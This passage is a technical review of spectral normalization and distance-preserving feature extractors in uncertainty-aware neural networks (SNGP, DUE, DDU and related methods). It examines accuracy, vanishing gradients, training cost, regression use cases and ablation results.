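Neither procedure accounts for the lower bound. Both use only familiar data, so they set c to 6 if the network needs that value to classify well, even though the proof then gives no positive lower bound. A designer could instead choose c from the proof, but would have to accept whatever accuracy resulted. For 12 blocks to preserve at least 35% of every distance, each branch needs α = 1/12. With two convolutions per branch, this requires c = 0.29, about a twentieth of SNGP's value.

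Whether a method preserves accuracy is partly a matter of judgement. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe c = 3 as the lowest cap without a significant effect on accuracy, and DUE reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.2% for a standard network. On 10,000 test images that is 440 errors instead of 380, though the cap may not have caused all 60 extra errors.

A loose cap also makes other settings easier to choose. Liu and colleagues found that SNGP works with a fixed length scale of 2 on most tasks, probably because the extractor can adjust the scale of its features during training. An extractor with an upper bound close to 1 can't adjust that scale much, so the length scale would probably need tuning as well.

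### Accuracy with loose caps

The table gives SNGP's coefficient for each task and the average test accuracy, in percent, of the four versions that Liu and colleagues trained:

| Task | c | Plain | Normalization | Gaussian process | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
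| Assistant requests | 0.95 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| Bacterial DNA | 10 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

Normalization changes accuracy by at most 0.2 points on both clean and corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-100, for example, the plain and normalized networks both reach 55.0%. A cap of 6 probably seldom takes effect, so these results give little evidence of how much accuracy a network loses when the cap does restrain it.

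The text classifier is the only model with a spectral normalization cap below 1, at 0.95. Normalization lowers its accuracy by 1.1 points with a linear output layer but raises it by 0.7 points with a Gaussian process. The normalized layer has no shortcut around it, so the drop in accuracy can't come from a residual block shrinking to the identity. This result therefore doesn't show how tight caps affect residual networks.

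The DNA classifier, which has one convolution and one dense hidden layer, also has no shortcuts. Normalization improves its accuracy with either output layer, probably by reducing overfitting.

DDU gives a cleaner test of c = 3 because it trains an ordinary softmax classifier and fits its densities only afterwards. Mukhoti and colleagues averaged 25 runs and found that the normalized network reached 95.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.98% for the plain network. On CIFAR-100 it reached 80.98% against 80.26%, but it also had leaky ReLU and average pooling in the shortcuts. Capping the convolutions at 3 therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. DUE's 0.6-point loss more likely comes from its Gaussian process or its additional cap on batch normalization.

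### Accuracy with caps below 1

Behrmann and colleagues trained invertible residual networks with five different coefficients, all below 1, and compared them with an unconstrained network of the same architecture and a standard ResNet-164 of similar size. The invertible networks with the larger coefficients were competitive at classification.

Depth accounts for much of this result. The CIFAR networks had 54 blocks with three convolutions per branch. At c = 0.9, the whole stack can stretch a distance by a factor of up to 7 × 10¹² and shrink it to as little as 2 × 10⁻³¹ of its length. With limits this loose, there is little reason to expect a loss of accuracy. At c = 0.5, the limits would be about 580 and 0.0007, which is still a wide range. A coefficient below 1 therefore does little to guarantee that a deep network preserves distances well.

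Wang and colleagues' certified SNGP network lost much more accuracy. At c = 0.95 it reached 36.9% on CIFAR-100, about half the accuracy of the version with batch normalization. The certified network was far shallower than the invertible residual networks, and its bounds allowed a total stretch of only about 3,000 across its three components. The lack of batch normalization probably accounts for part of the loss.

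BiLipNet's higher accuracy under the same bounds indicates that part of the loss in accuracy depends on how well the branches use the Lipschitz constant they are allowed. *Invertible DenseNets* (2020) reports a smaller gain of this kind for generative models. It compares Residual Flow, which generates images with invertible residual blocks, with a version in which each layer of a branch also receives the outputs of the earlier layers. On MNIST, with a coefficient of 0.93 for both, the denser branches reduced the average code length of an image from 1.08 to 1.05 bits per dimension, and a learned weighting of the connections reduced it to 1.04. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 3.42, 3.41 and 3.39.

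### How much of the gap comes from the loss

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2021) argues that classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit any decision boundary, and that much of their apparent disadvantage comes from the loss function and its temperature.

Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant doesn't restrict which decision boundaries it can have. If a classifier's score f has Lipschitz constant L, then f/L has constant 1 and the same sign everywhere, so it makes the same decisions. For any boundary, one can also use the distance to the boundary as the score, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by some distance can't change this score by more than that distance.

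A Lipschitz constraint can keep the loss high even for correct predictions, depending on the temperature τ. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a score f, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f)), where τ is normally 1. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, its absolute value is at most 0.1 for an input 0.1 away from the decision boundary. The loss for a correct prediction is then at least 0.64 at τ = 1, just below the 0.69 for a random guess, but can fall to 0.00005 at τ = 100.

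A low temperature also changes which examples training emphasizes. The gradient of the loss with respect to an example's score f has a magnitude proportional to 1/(1 + exp(τ·y·f)). At τ = 1, this factor is 0.475 for a correctly classified input with a score of magnitude 0.1 and 0.525 for a misclassified input with a score of the same size. Training therefore pushes correct examples further from the boundary almost as strongly as it corrects errors. At τ = 100, the factor is nearly zero for the correct example, and training concentrates on the errors. A low temperature thus produces larger margins, which make the classifier more robust to small changes, but it reduces accuracy.

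SNGP, DUE and DDU mostly avoid this problem because they cap only the extractor. The output layer's weights can grow during training, which has the same effect as a higher τ.

The argument doesn't establish how a two-sided bound affects accuracy, however. Dividing all the features by L also divides the lower bound by L, so the ratio L2/L1 stays the same. An extractor with a lower bound also can't produce every boundary. In the disc-and-ring example with no third coordinate, residual blocks with contractive branches map the plane onto itself without folding or tearing it. A linear output layer divides the feature plane along a straight line, which runs to infinity in both directions, so the corresponding boundary among the inputs must too. It can't be a circle around the disc, whatever the loss or temperature. Adding a coordinate or using an output layer that measures distance to a centroid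 removes this obstacle.

Béthune and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks are difficult to train. Gradient descent may not find a suitable function even if one exists.

### Vanishing gradients

During training, backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss from the output back to the first layer. Luo and colleagues note that a function's Lipschitz constant also bounds its gradient. Therefore, in a plain stack of 28 layers with norms of at most 0.9, at most about 5% of the gradient's length can reach the first layer.

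Gradients in most directions fall below this bound, because a cap limits only the largest singular value. In a large square matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the largest singular value is about twice the root mean square of all of them. Rescaling such a matrix to a spectral norm of 1 therefore makes it halve the length of a typical gradient. After 28 such layers, about four billionths of the length remains, before the activation functions reduce it further. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this loss.

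Residual connections also largely prevent the gradient from vanishing. The shortcut carries the gradient back unchanged, and the branch adds or subtracts at most α times its length. Each block therefore multiplies the gradient's length by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, the same limits that hold for distances. After 12 blocks, the gradient is guaranteed to keep about 35% of its length at α = 1/12, but only a negligible fraction at α = 0.9.

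### Learning rates, weight decay and batch normalization

Reports differ on whether normalization requires new training settings. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE with the standard settings for a Wide ResNet and did no tuning. DUE also doesn't need the separate pretraining phase that older deep kernel learning methods had needed. But the same group trained those older methods from scratch with DUE's settings and no constraint on the extractor, and reached accuracies of about 94%. Training was therefore probably stable for some reason other than normalization.

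For SNGP, Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.08 on CIFAR-100, and trained for 250 epochs instead of 200. For BERT, they halved the learning rate but needed only 40 epochs instead of 150. They chose these settings for the complete method, so some or all of the changes may be due to the Gaussian process.

Liu et al. and Mukhoti et al. both consider spectral normalization more stable than the two-sided gradient penalty in residual networks. With a Gaussian-process output on CIFAR-100, adding the penalty lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 79.7%, while spectral normalization left it unchanged.

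*Invertible DenseNets* reports unstable results when training the original Residual Flow on MNIST, suggests the spectral normalization coefficient as a possible cause, and sets it to 0.93 for all models. If a whole branch has a Lipschitz constant of α = 0.99, the inverse of its block can stretch distances a hundredfold, compared with about fourteenfold at 0.93.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, works differently when the cap is active. Suppose the program stores a raw matrix W and, whenever its norm exceeds c, runs the network with a copy scaled down to norm c. The scale of W then has no effect on the output, so weight decay can't make the function simpler, but it does change the speed of learning. Doubling W halves its gradient, so each update changes W by only a quarter as much relative to its size. Weight decay counteracts this slowdown by keeping W small.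 Once the norm falls below c, the cap no longer applies and weight decay has its usual effect. With or without a cap, the scale of a convolution's weights has almost no effect on the output if batch normalization directly follows, because batch normalization cancels it.

A penalty on large spectral norms, instead of a cap, seems to combine well with weight decay. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) tests one that uses Singla and Feizi's bound, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

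| Training | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.10% | 73.84% |
| Penalty on spectral norms | 73.55% | 74.83% |

The penalty raises accuracy by 0.45 points without weight decay and by 0.99 points with it. The differences are small, and the comparison does not include the spread between runs, but there is no sign that the penalty lowers accuracy.

The same paper measured the norm of each convolution combined with the batch normalization after it. Penalizing the convolutions lowered this combined norm too. Shrinking the weights alone could not have done this, because batch normalization would have cancelled the change. Either the penalty must have altered the relative sizes of the singular values, or training must have led to different batch normalization scales.

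### Computing time

One round of power iteration takes two matrix-vector products, while training a dense layer takes about three per example, one forward and two backward. One round therefore adds about 2% to the layer's arithmetic with a batch of 32 examples, and about 0.5% with a batch of 128. For a convolution, power iteration on the full operator adds a similar share, while using the reshaped kernel adds far less because the calculation isn't repeated at every position in the image.

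Measured times vary more than this estimate suggests. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 1 minute 47 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch with DUE and 1 minute 43 seconds with a standard Wide ResNet. The difference of about 4% includes the time for the Gaussian process, so normalization alone adds less.

Behrmann and colleagues report a much larger overhead. On four graphics cards, with one round of power iteration, a forward and backward pass on 128 images took 0.5 seconds with normalization and 0.2 seconds without it. The network has 162 convolutions in the branches of its 54 blocks, so normalization adds about 2 milliseconds per convolution. This is probably because power iteration on a single vector takes a minimum time per layer, even though it leaves most of a graphics processor idle. That minimum is a small share of the running time in a Wide ResNet, which has few layers with a lot of computation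 in each, and a much larger share in a deep, narrow network.

A tighter cap makes the inverse faster to compute, but distance-based uncertainty methods do not need the inverse. Behrmann and colleagues found that lowering the cap c by 0.2 roughly halved the number of fixed-point iterations needed for full convergence.

After training, the program can store the rescaled weights, and normalization then adds nothing to the time for a prediction.

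The search for c can easily take more computing time than power iteration. Every candidate needs its own training run, so trying 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and 3 takes about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks. SNGP's 50 additional epochs on CIFAR add 25% to each run. Tuning c from scratch therefore saves little training computation compared with an ensemble, but each prediction still needs only one network.

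## Regression and other low-dimensional tasks

Regression predicts a number instead of a class. Many regression tasks have inputs of only a few dozen numbers, such as a patient's record or the joint positions of a robot arm. A network for such data doesn't need to downsample an image and can use dense layers, for which power iteration estimates the spectral norm well. It can therefore come close to meeting the conditions of the proof for contractive branches.

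Distances between records avoid the problems of pixel distance, but they depend on the units of the variables. Suppose two infants differ by 500 grams in weight and their mothers by ten years in age. The records are about 500 apart if weight is in grams and about 10 apart if it is in kilograms. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removes this dependence but treats all variables as equally important.

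### Widening the input

Every block in a residual network must have the same input and output dimension, so a network with 128 features per block must first map a two-dimensional input to 128 dimensions. For their one- and two-dimensional experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) do this using a linear layer with no activation function.

Such a layer computes Wx + b, where W has more rows than columns. The shift b cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the layer multiplies distances by a factor between s and S, the smallest and largest singular values of W. With L residual blocks after it, the bounds for the whole network are

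s(1 − α)^L ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ S(1 + α)^L ‖x − y‖.

The lower bound is positive only if s is positive, which requires that no column of W be a linear combination of the others. The matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meets this condition, with s = 1 and S = 1.73. The matrix with rows (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) also maps two numbers to three, but its output depends only on the sum of the two inputs, so it gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same output.

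Spectral normalization controls S but not s here, as with a learned projection on the shortcut. Random starting weights usually give a reasonable s, roughly 80% of S for a layer with 2 inputs and 128 outputs and 40% for one with 21 inputs and 128 outputs, but training can reduce it. A designer can prevent this by copying the input and filling the other features with zeros, or by keeping the columns of W perpendicular and equally long. Zanotta and colleagues achieve the same effect by adding each coordinate to its sine-and-cosine code.

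A ReLU after the widening layer can remove the lower bound. If the input is one number and the layer's weights are 1 and 1, every negative input maps to (0, 0). Weights of 1 and −1 keep all inputs distinct, because positive inputs appear in the first feature and negative ones in the second. Omitting the ReLU avoids having to check for weights of opposite sign.

### The same extractor with two output layers

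A constrained extractor doesn't guarantee sensible uncertainty estimates, even in one dimension. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted DUE and SNGP to a one-dimensional function with a gap in the training data, using the same settings for everything the two methods share. With 1,000 training points, both methods gave high uncertainty in the gap. With a million points from the same distribution, DUE's uncertainty there stayed high, but SNGP's fell almost to its level near the data.

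The cause is that SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of a fixed number of cosine functions. Its uncertainty comes only from the weights, which enough data will determine precisely, even if all the data lie outside the gap. DUE's inducing points don't have this problem.

### Deferring uncertain cases to an expert

The main applied test of DUE uses data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP). The task is to predict how much a treatment would change a particular child's outcome, which requires data on similar children both with and without the treatment. Where either group is missing, a good model should be uncertain, and an expert should decide instead.

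DUE predicts the child's outcome with and without treatment and takes the difference as the estimated effect. The variance of this difference measures the uncertainty of the estimate. DUE has to model the two outcomes jointly to compute this variance, because it depends on their correlation. If each outcome has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 0.2, whereas treating them as independent would give 2.

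The dataset has about 750 records and includes the true treatment effect for each, which is known only because the outcomes are simulated. A real child either gets the treatment or doesn't, so only one outcome can be observed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues ran 1,000 cross-validation trials, each with 63% of the records for training, 27% for validation and 10% for testing. In each trial they deferred 10% of the test cases, or seven or eight children, and measured the root mean squared error on the rest. They also tested a harder version, in which the test records differ systematically from the training records, and deferred half the cases.

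| Method | IHDP, random deferral | IHDP, most uncertain deferred | Shifted, random deferral | Shifted, most uncertain deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (decision trees) | 1.90 | 1.60 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| TARNet with dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| CEVAE with dropout | 1.80 | 1.47 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| DKLITE | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

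DUE has the lowest error in every column. On the standard version, deferring its most uncertain cases instead of random ones cuts the error by 47%, from 0.91 to 0.48, compared with 33% for the ensemble. If we treat these averages as results from a single test set, the 10% of cases that DUE deferred account for about 75% of its squared error, compared with about 60% for the ensemble.

DUE's advantage is smaller on the shifted version, where detecting unfamiliar records should matter most. Deferral reduces DUE's error by 36%, the ensemble's by 32%, and that of the single TARNet with dropout by 45%, although that network starts from a much higher error.

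These figures don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because van Amersfoort and colleagues did not run DUE without it on these data. DUE is more accurate even with random deferral, but this advantage could come from its Gaussian process or from ordinary regularization on fewer than 500 training records. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also write that DUE and both versions of TARNet use the same feature extractor. If that includes spectral normalization, the constraint can't explain DUE's lead over TARNet. DKLITE also combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, but it differs from DUE in more than the constraint, because it trains the network partly to reconstruct its input.

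The extractor has three layers of 200 units, each with a coefficient of 0.95, and uses the ELU activation function, which has Lipschitz constant 1. If each layer is a residual block with one linear map, as in the toy experiments, the three blocks together are guaranteed to preserve at least 0.05³, or about 1/8000, of the original distance between inputs. The network may therefore meet the conditions of the proof, but such a small lower bound hardly explains the result.

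The paper describes adding the treatment variable to the input in the main text, but to the features in the appendix. In the second case, the extractor can't merge a treated child with an untreated one, because their features always differ by at least 1.

The comparison does not include an exact Gaussian process on the raw variables, which would also be practical with so few training records and would preserve the input distances perfectly.

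### A multi-output Gaussian process that meets the conditions

Jiang and colleagues' model of May 2026 is a multi-output Gaussian process, which predicts many related quantities at once, such as the temperature at thousands of locations. The model learns a short vector to describe each output, joins it to the input and passes the result through a residual network with spectral normalization. A radial basis function then compares the features.

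The network has three blocks and doesn't change the dimension. For the temperature data, the input has one number and the output's vector has three, four in total. A dense layer from four numbers to four has 16 weights and 4 biases. Three such layers have 60 parameters, the number Jiang and colleagues list, and the other parameter counts fit the same pattern. The network therefore needs no widening layer or learned projection, and c < 1 is enough for both bounds, as long as power iteration estimates the norms accurately.

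Jiang and colleagues removed spectral normalization in one ablation and replaced the whole network with the identity map in another. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data over ten runs, where lower is better. It also gives the lower bound that follows from c, (1 − c)³:

| Data | c | Lower bound L1 | No normalization | Normalization | No network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
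| Brain signals (EEG) | 0.005 | 0.985 | 4.109 | 0.814 | 1.153 |
| Robot arm (SARCOS) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.112 | −0.485 | −0.336 |
| Air temperature, random gaps | 0.1 | 0.73 | −1.401 | −1.564 | −1.554 |
| Air temperature, long gaps | 0.1 | 0.73 | −0.895 | −1.503 | −1.474 |
| Sea temperature, new locations | 0.7 | 0.027 | −0.400 | −0.439 | −0.420 |

Normalization helps on all five tasks in this ablation, which changes nothing else in the model. The gains are large on the brain signals and the robot arm, but results without normalization also vary widely between runs. For the robot arm, the mean squared error was 0.317 without normalization, with a standard deviation of 0.447, and 0.022 with normalization, with little variation between runs. Some unnormalized runs probably failed badly while others did well.

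The last column shows that most of the benefit comes from preventing the network from making results worse. Without any network, the model does almost as well on the temperature data, and its mean squared error on the brain signals falls from 0.115 to 0.096. The network clearly improves both measures only on the robot arm, which has 21 input variables and far more data than the brain signals.

On the robot arm, the task where the network is most useful, the best coefficient was 1.0, which is too loose to guarantee a positive lower bound. The likelihood was almost as good at 1.5 (−0.470) but clearly worse at 0.1 (−0.363), the only one of the three values that guarantees such a bound.

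Jiang and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that a moderate cap works best, but the evidence from the brain signals is weak. At c = 0.005 the network can change distances by at most about 1.5%, and at 0.001 by about 0.3%, so both models are practically the same as the one with no network. Their scores nevertheless range from 0.814 to 1.371, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.1, so the apparent optimum is probably noise. On the temperature data, changing the cap made little difference.

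The guarantee also doesn't cover the steps before and after the network. The network's input includes learned vectors that describe the outputs, and training can give two different outputs nearly the same vector. The radial basis function applied after the network has a separate length scale for each feature, and a feature with a very large length scale has almost no effect on the prediction.

Most of these tests also measure something other than feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that the likelihood of familiar test data can't show whether a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. The sea-temperature test comes closest to testing unfamiliar inputs, because the model predicts at 10,806 locations not in its training data. Normalization improves the score there by 0.039, about half the standard deviation of the runs without it.

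### Neural processes with limits on singular values

Venkataramanan and Denzler apply their penalty on each layer's smallest and largest singular values to regression networks without residual connections. For image features, the penalty did not account for directions lost in layers that reduce the dimension. In regression, the layers increase the dimension or keep it the same. The robot-arm network, for example, goes from 21 dimensions to 128 and stays at 128. The smallest singular value the algorithm computes is therefore the correct s, so the penalty discourages each layer from merging inputs, although three layers at the lower limit of 0.1 can still shrink a distance by a factor of 1,000.

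They tested the model on three datasets with several outputs, giving it 30 labelled examples at test time. The table compares it with an exact Gaussian process and with the best result among four other neural processes, chosen separately for each measure:

| Data | Measure | Gaussian process | Best other neural process | Distance-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Squared error | 0.998 | 0.938 | 0.886 |
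| | Calibration error | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| River water quality | Squared error | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
| | Calibration error | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Supply-chain demand | Squared error | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.887 |
| | Calibration error | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.088 |

The improvements are consistent except for the squared error on water quality. But the variables have unit variance, so always predicting the mean would give a squared error of about 1. All the models are therefore poor predictors here.

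In a more relevant test, the models were trained on simulated populations of predators and prey, then applied to historical records of hares and lynxes. The distance-informed model had a log-likelihood of −2.967 on the real data, compared with −4.897 for the next best neural process. The gap on simulated data was much smaller, 1.712 against 1.608. This suggests that the model handles a change in the data better, but the penalty may not be the reason, because the model's architecture also differs from the others' and the test did not include a version without the penalty.

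The only regression ablation adds the penalty to two convolutional neural processes on synthetic one-dimensional functions. The penalty improved log-likelihood and calibration error for both models on all three types of function. The largest drop in calibration error was from 0.190 to 0.073. However, neither model bases its predictions on distances between features, so the penalty may have helped as ordinary regularization. The ablation also has no version with only the upper limit, which gave most of the gain on images.

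The distance-informed model's uncertainty estimate may not reflect the preserved distances as intended. Venkataramanan and Denzler expect the weight of every labelled example to approach zero for a distant input, which would make the model fall back on an uninformative prior. But their formula divides the weights by their sum, so they always add up to 1. If there are two labelled examples, at scaled feature distances of 10 and 11 from an input, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, exactly the same as at distances of 1,000 and 1,001.

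In plots of one-dimensional functions, the model was usually more uncertain outside the training range than a neural process with ordinary attention, though it was sometimes overconfident. Venkataramanan and Denzler attribute this to the approximate constraint. The normalized weights could be another cause.

### Batteries and engines

Engineers who predict when a machine will fail have good reasons to want distance-based uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* points out that training data are scarce because running machines until they fail is slow and expensive. Predictions often have to cover operating conditions that the data don't include, and a wrong maintenance decision can be costly. The tutorial compares SNGP with Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and ensembles. Its case studies predict the lifetime of lithium-ion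 batteries from early measurements and the remaining life of aircraft engines.

Engineering design has less need for a constrained extractor. Designers have used Gaussian processes since the early 2000s as fast substitutes for slow simulations, usually within preset limits for each variable, so the model rarely has to extrapolate. When there are few variables, it can also measure distances between the inputs directly.

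### A constraint on the head alone

The vision-transformer head that Schäfer and colleagues published in May 2026 keeps much less of the guarantee than Jiang and colleagues' model, which normalizes every layer between the input and the kernel. Schäfer and colleagues constrain only the last two layers and acknowledge that this doesn't make the whole network bi-Lipschitz.

Even if pretraining has prevented collapse in the transformer, as they assume, the head can't preserve a lower bound. It turns the transformer's long feature vector into one score per class. Their four datasets of medical and industrial images have only four to eight classes, so the head must give many different feature vectors the same scores.

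The head draws its weights at random 50 times and uses the standard deviation of the resulting class probabilities as its uncertainty. Unlike a radial basis function, it does not measure distance from the training data. Because its layers have no bias terms, a feature vector of all zeros gives scores of zero in every draw, so the standard deviation is zero however far that vector is from the training features.
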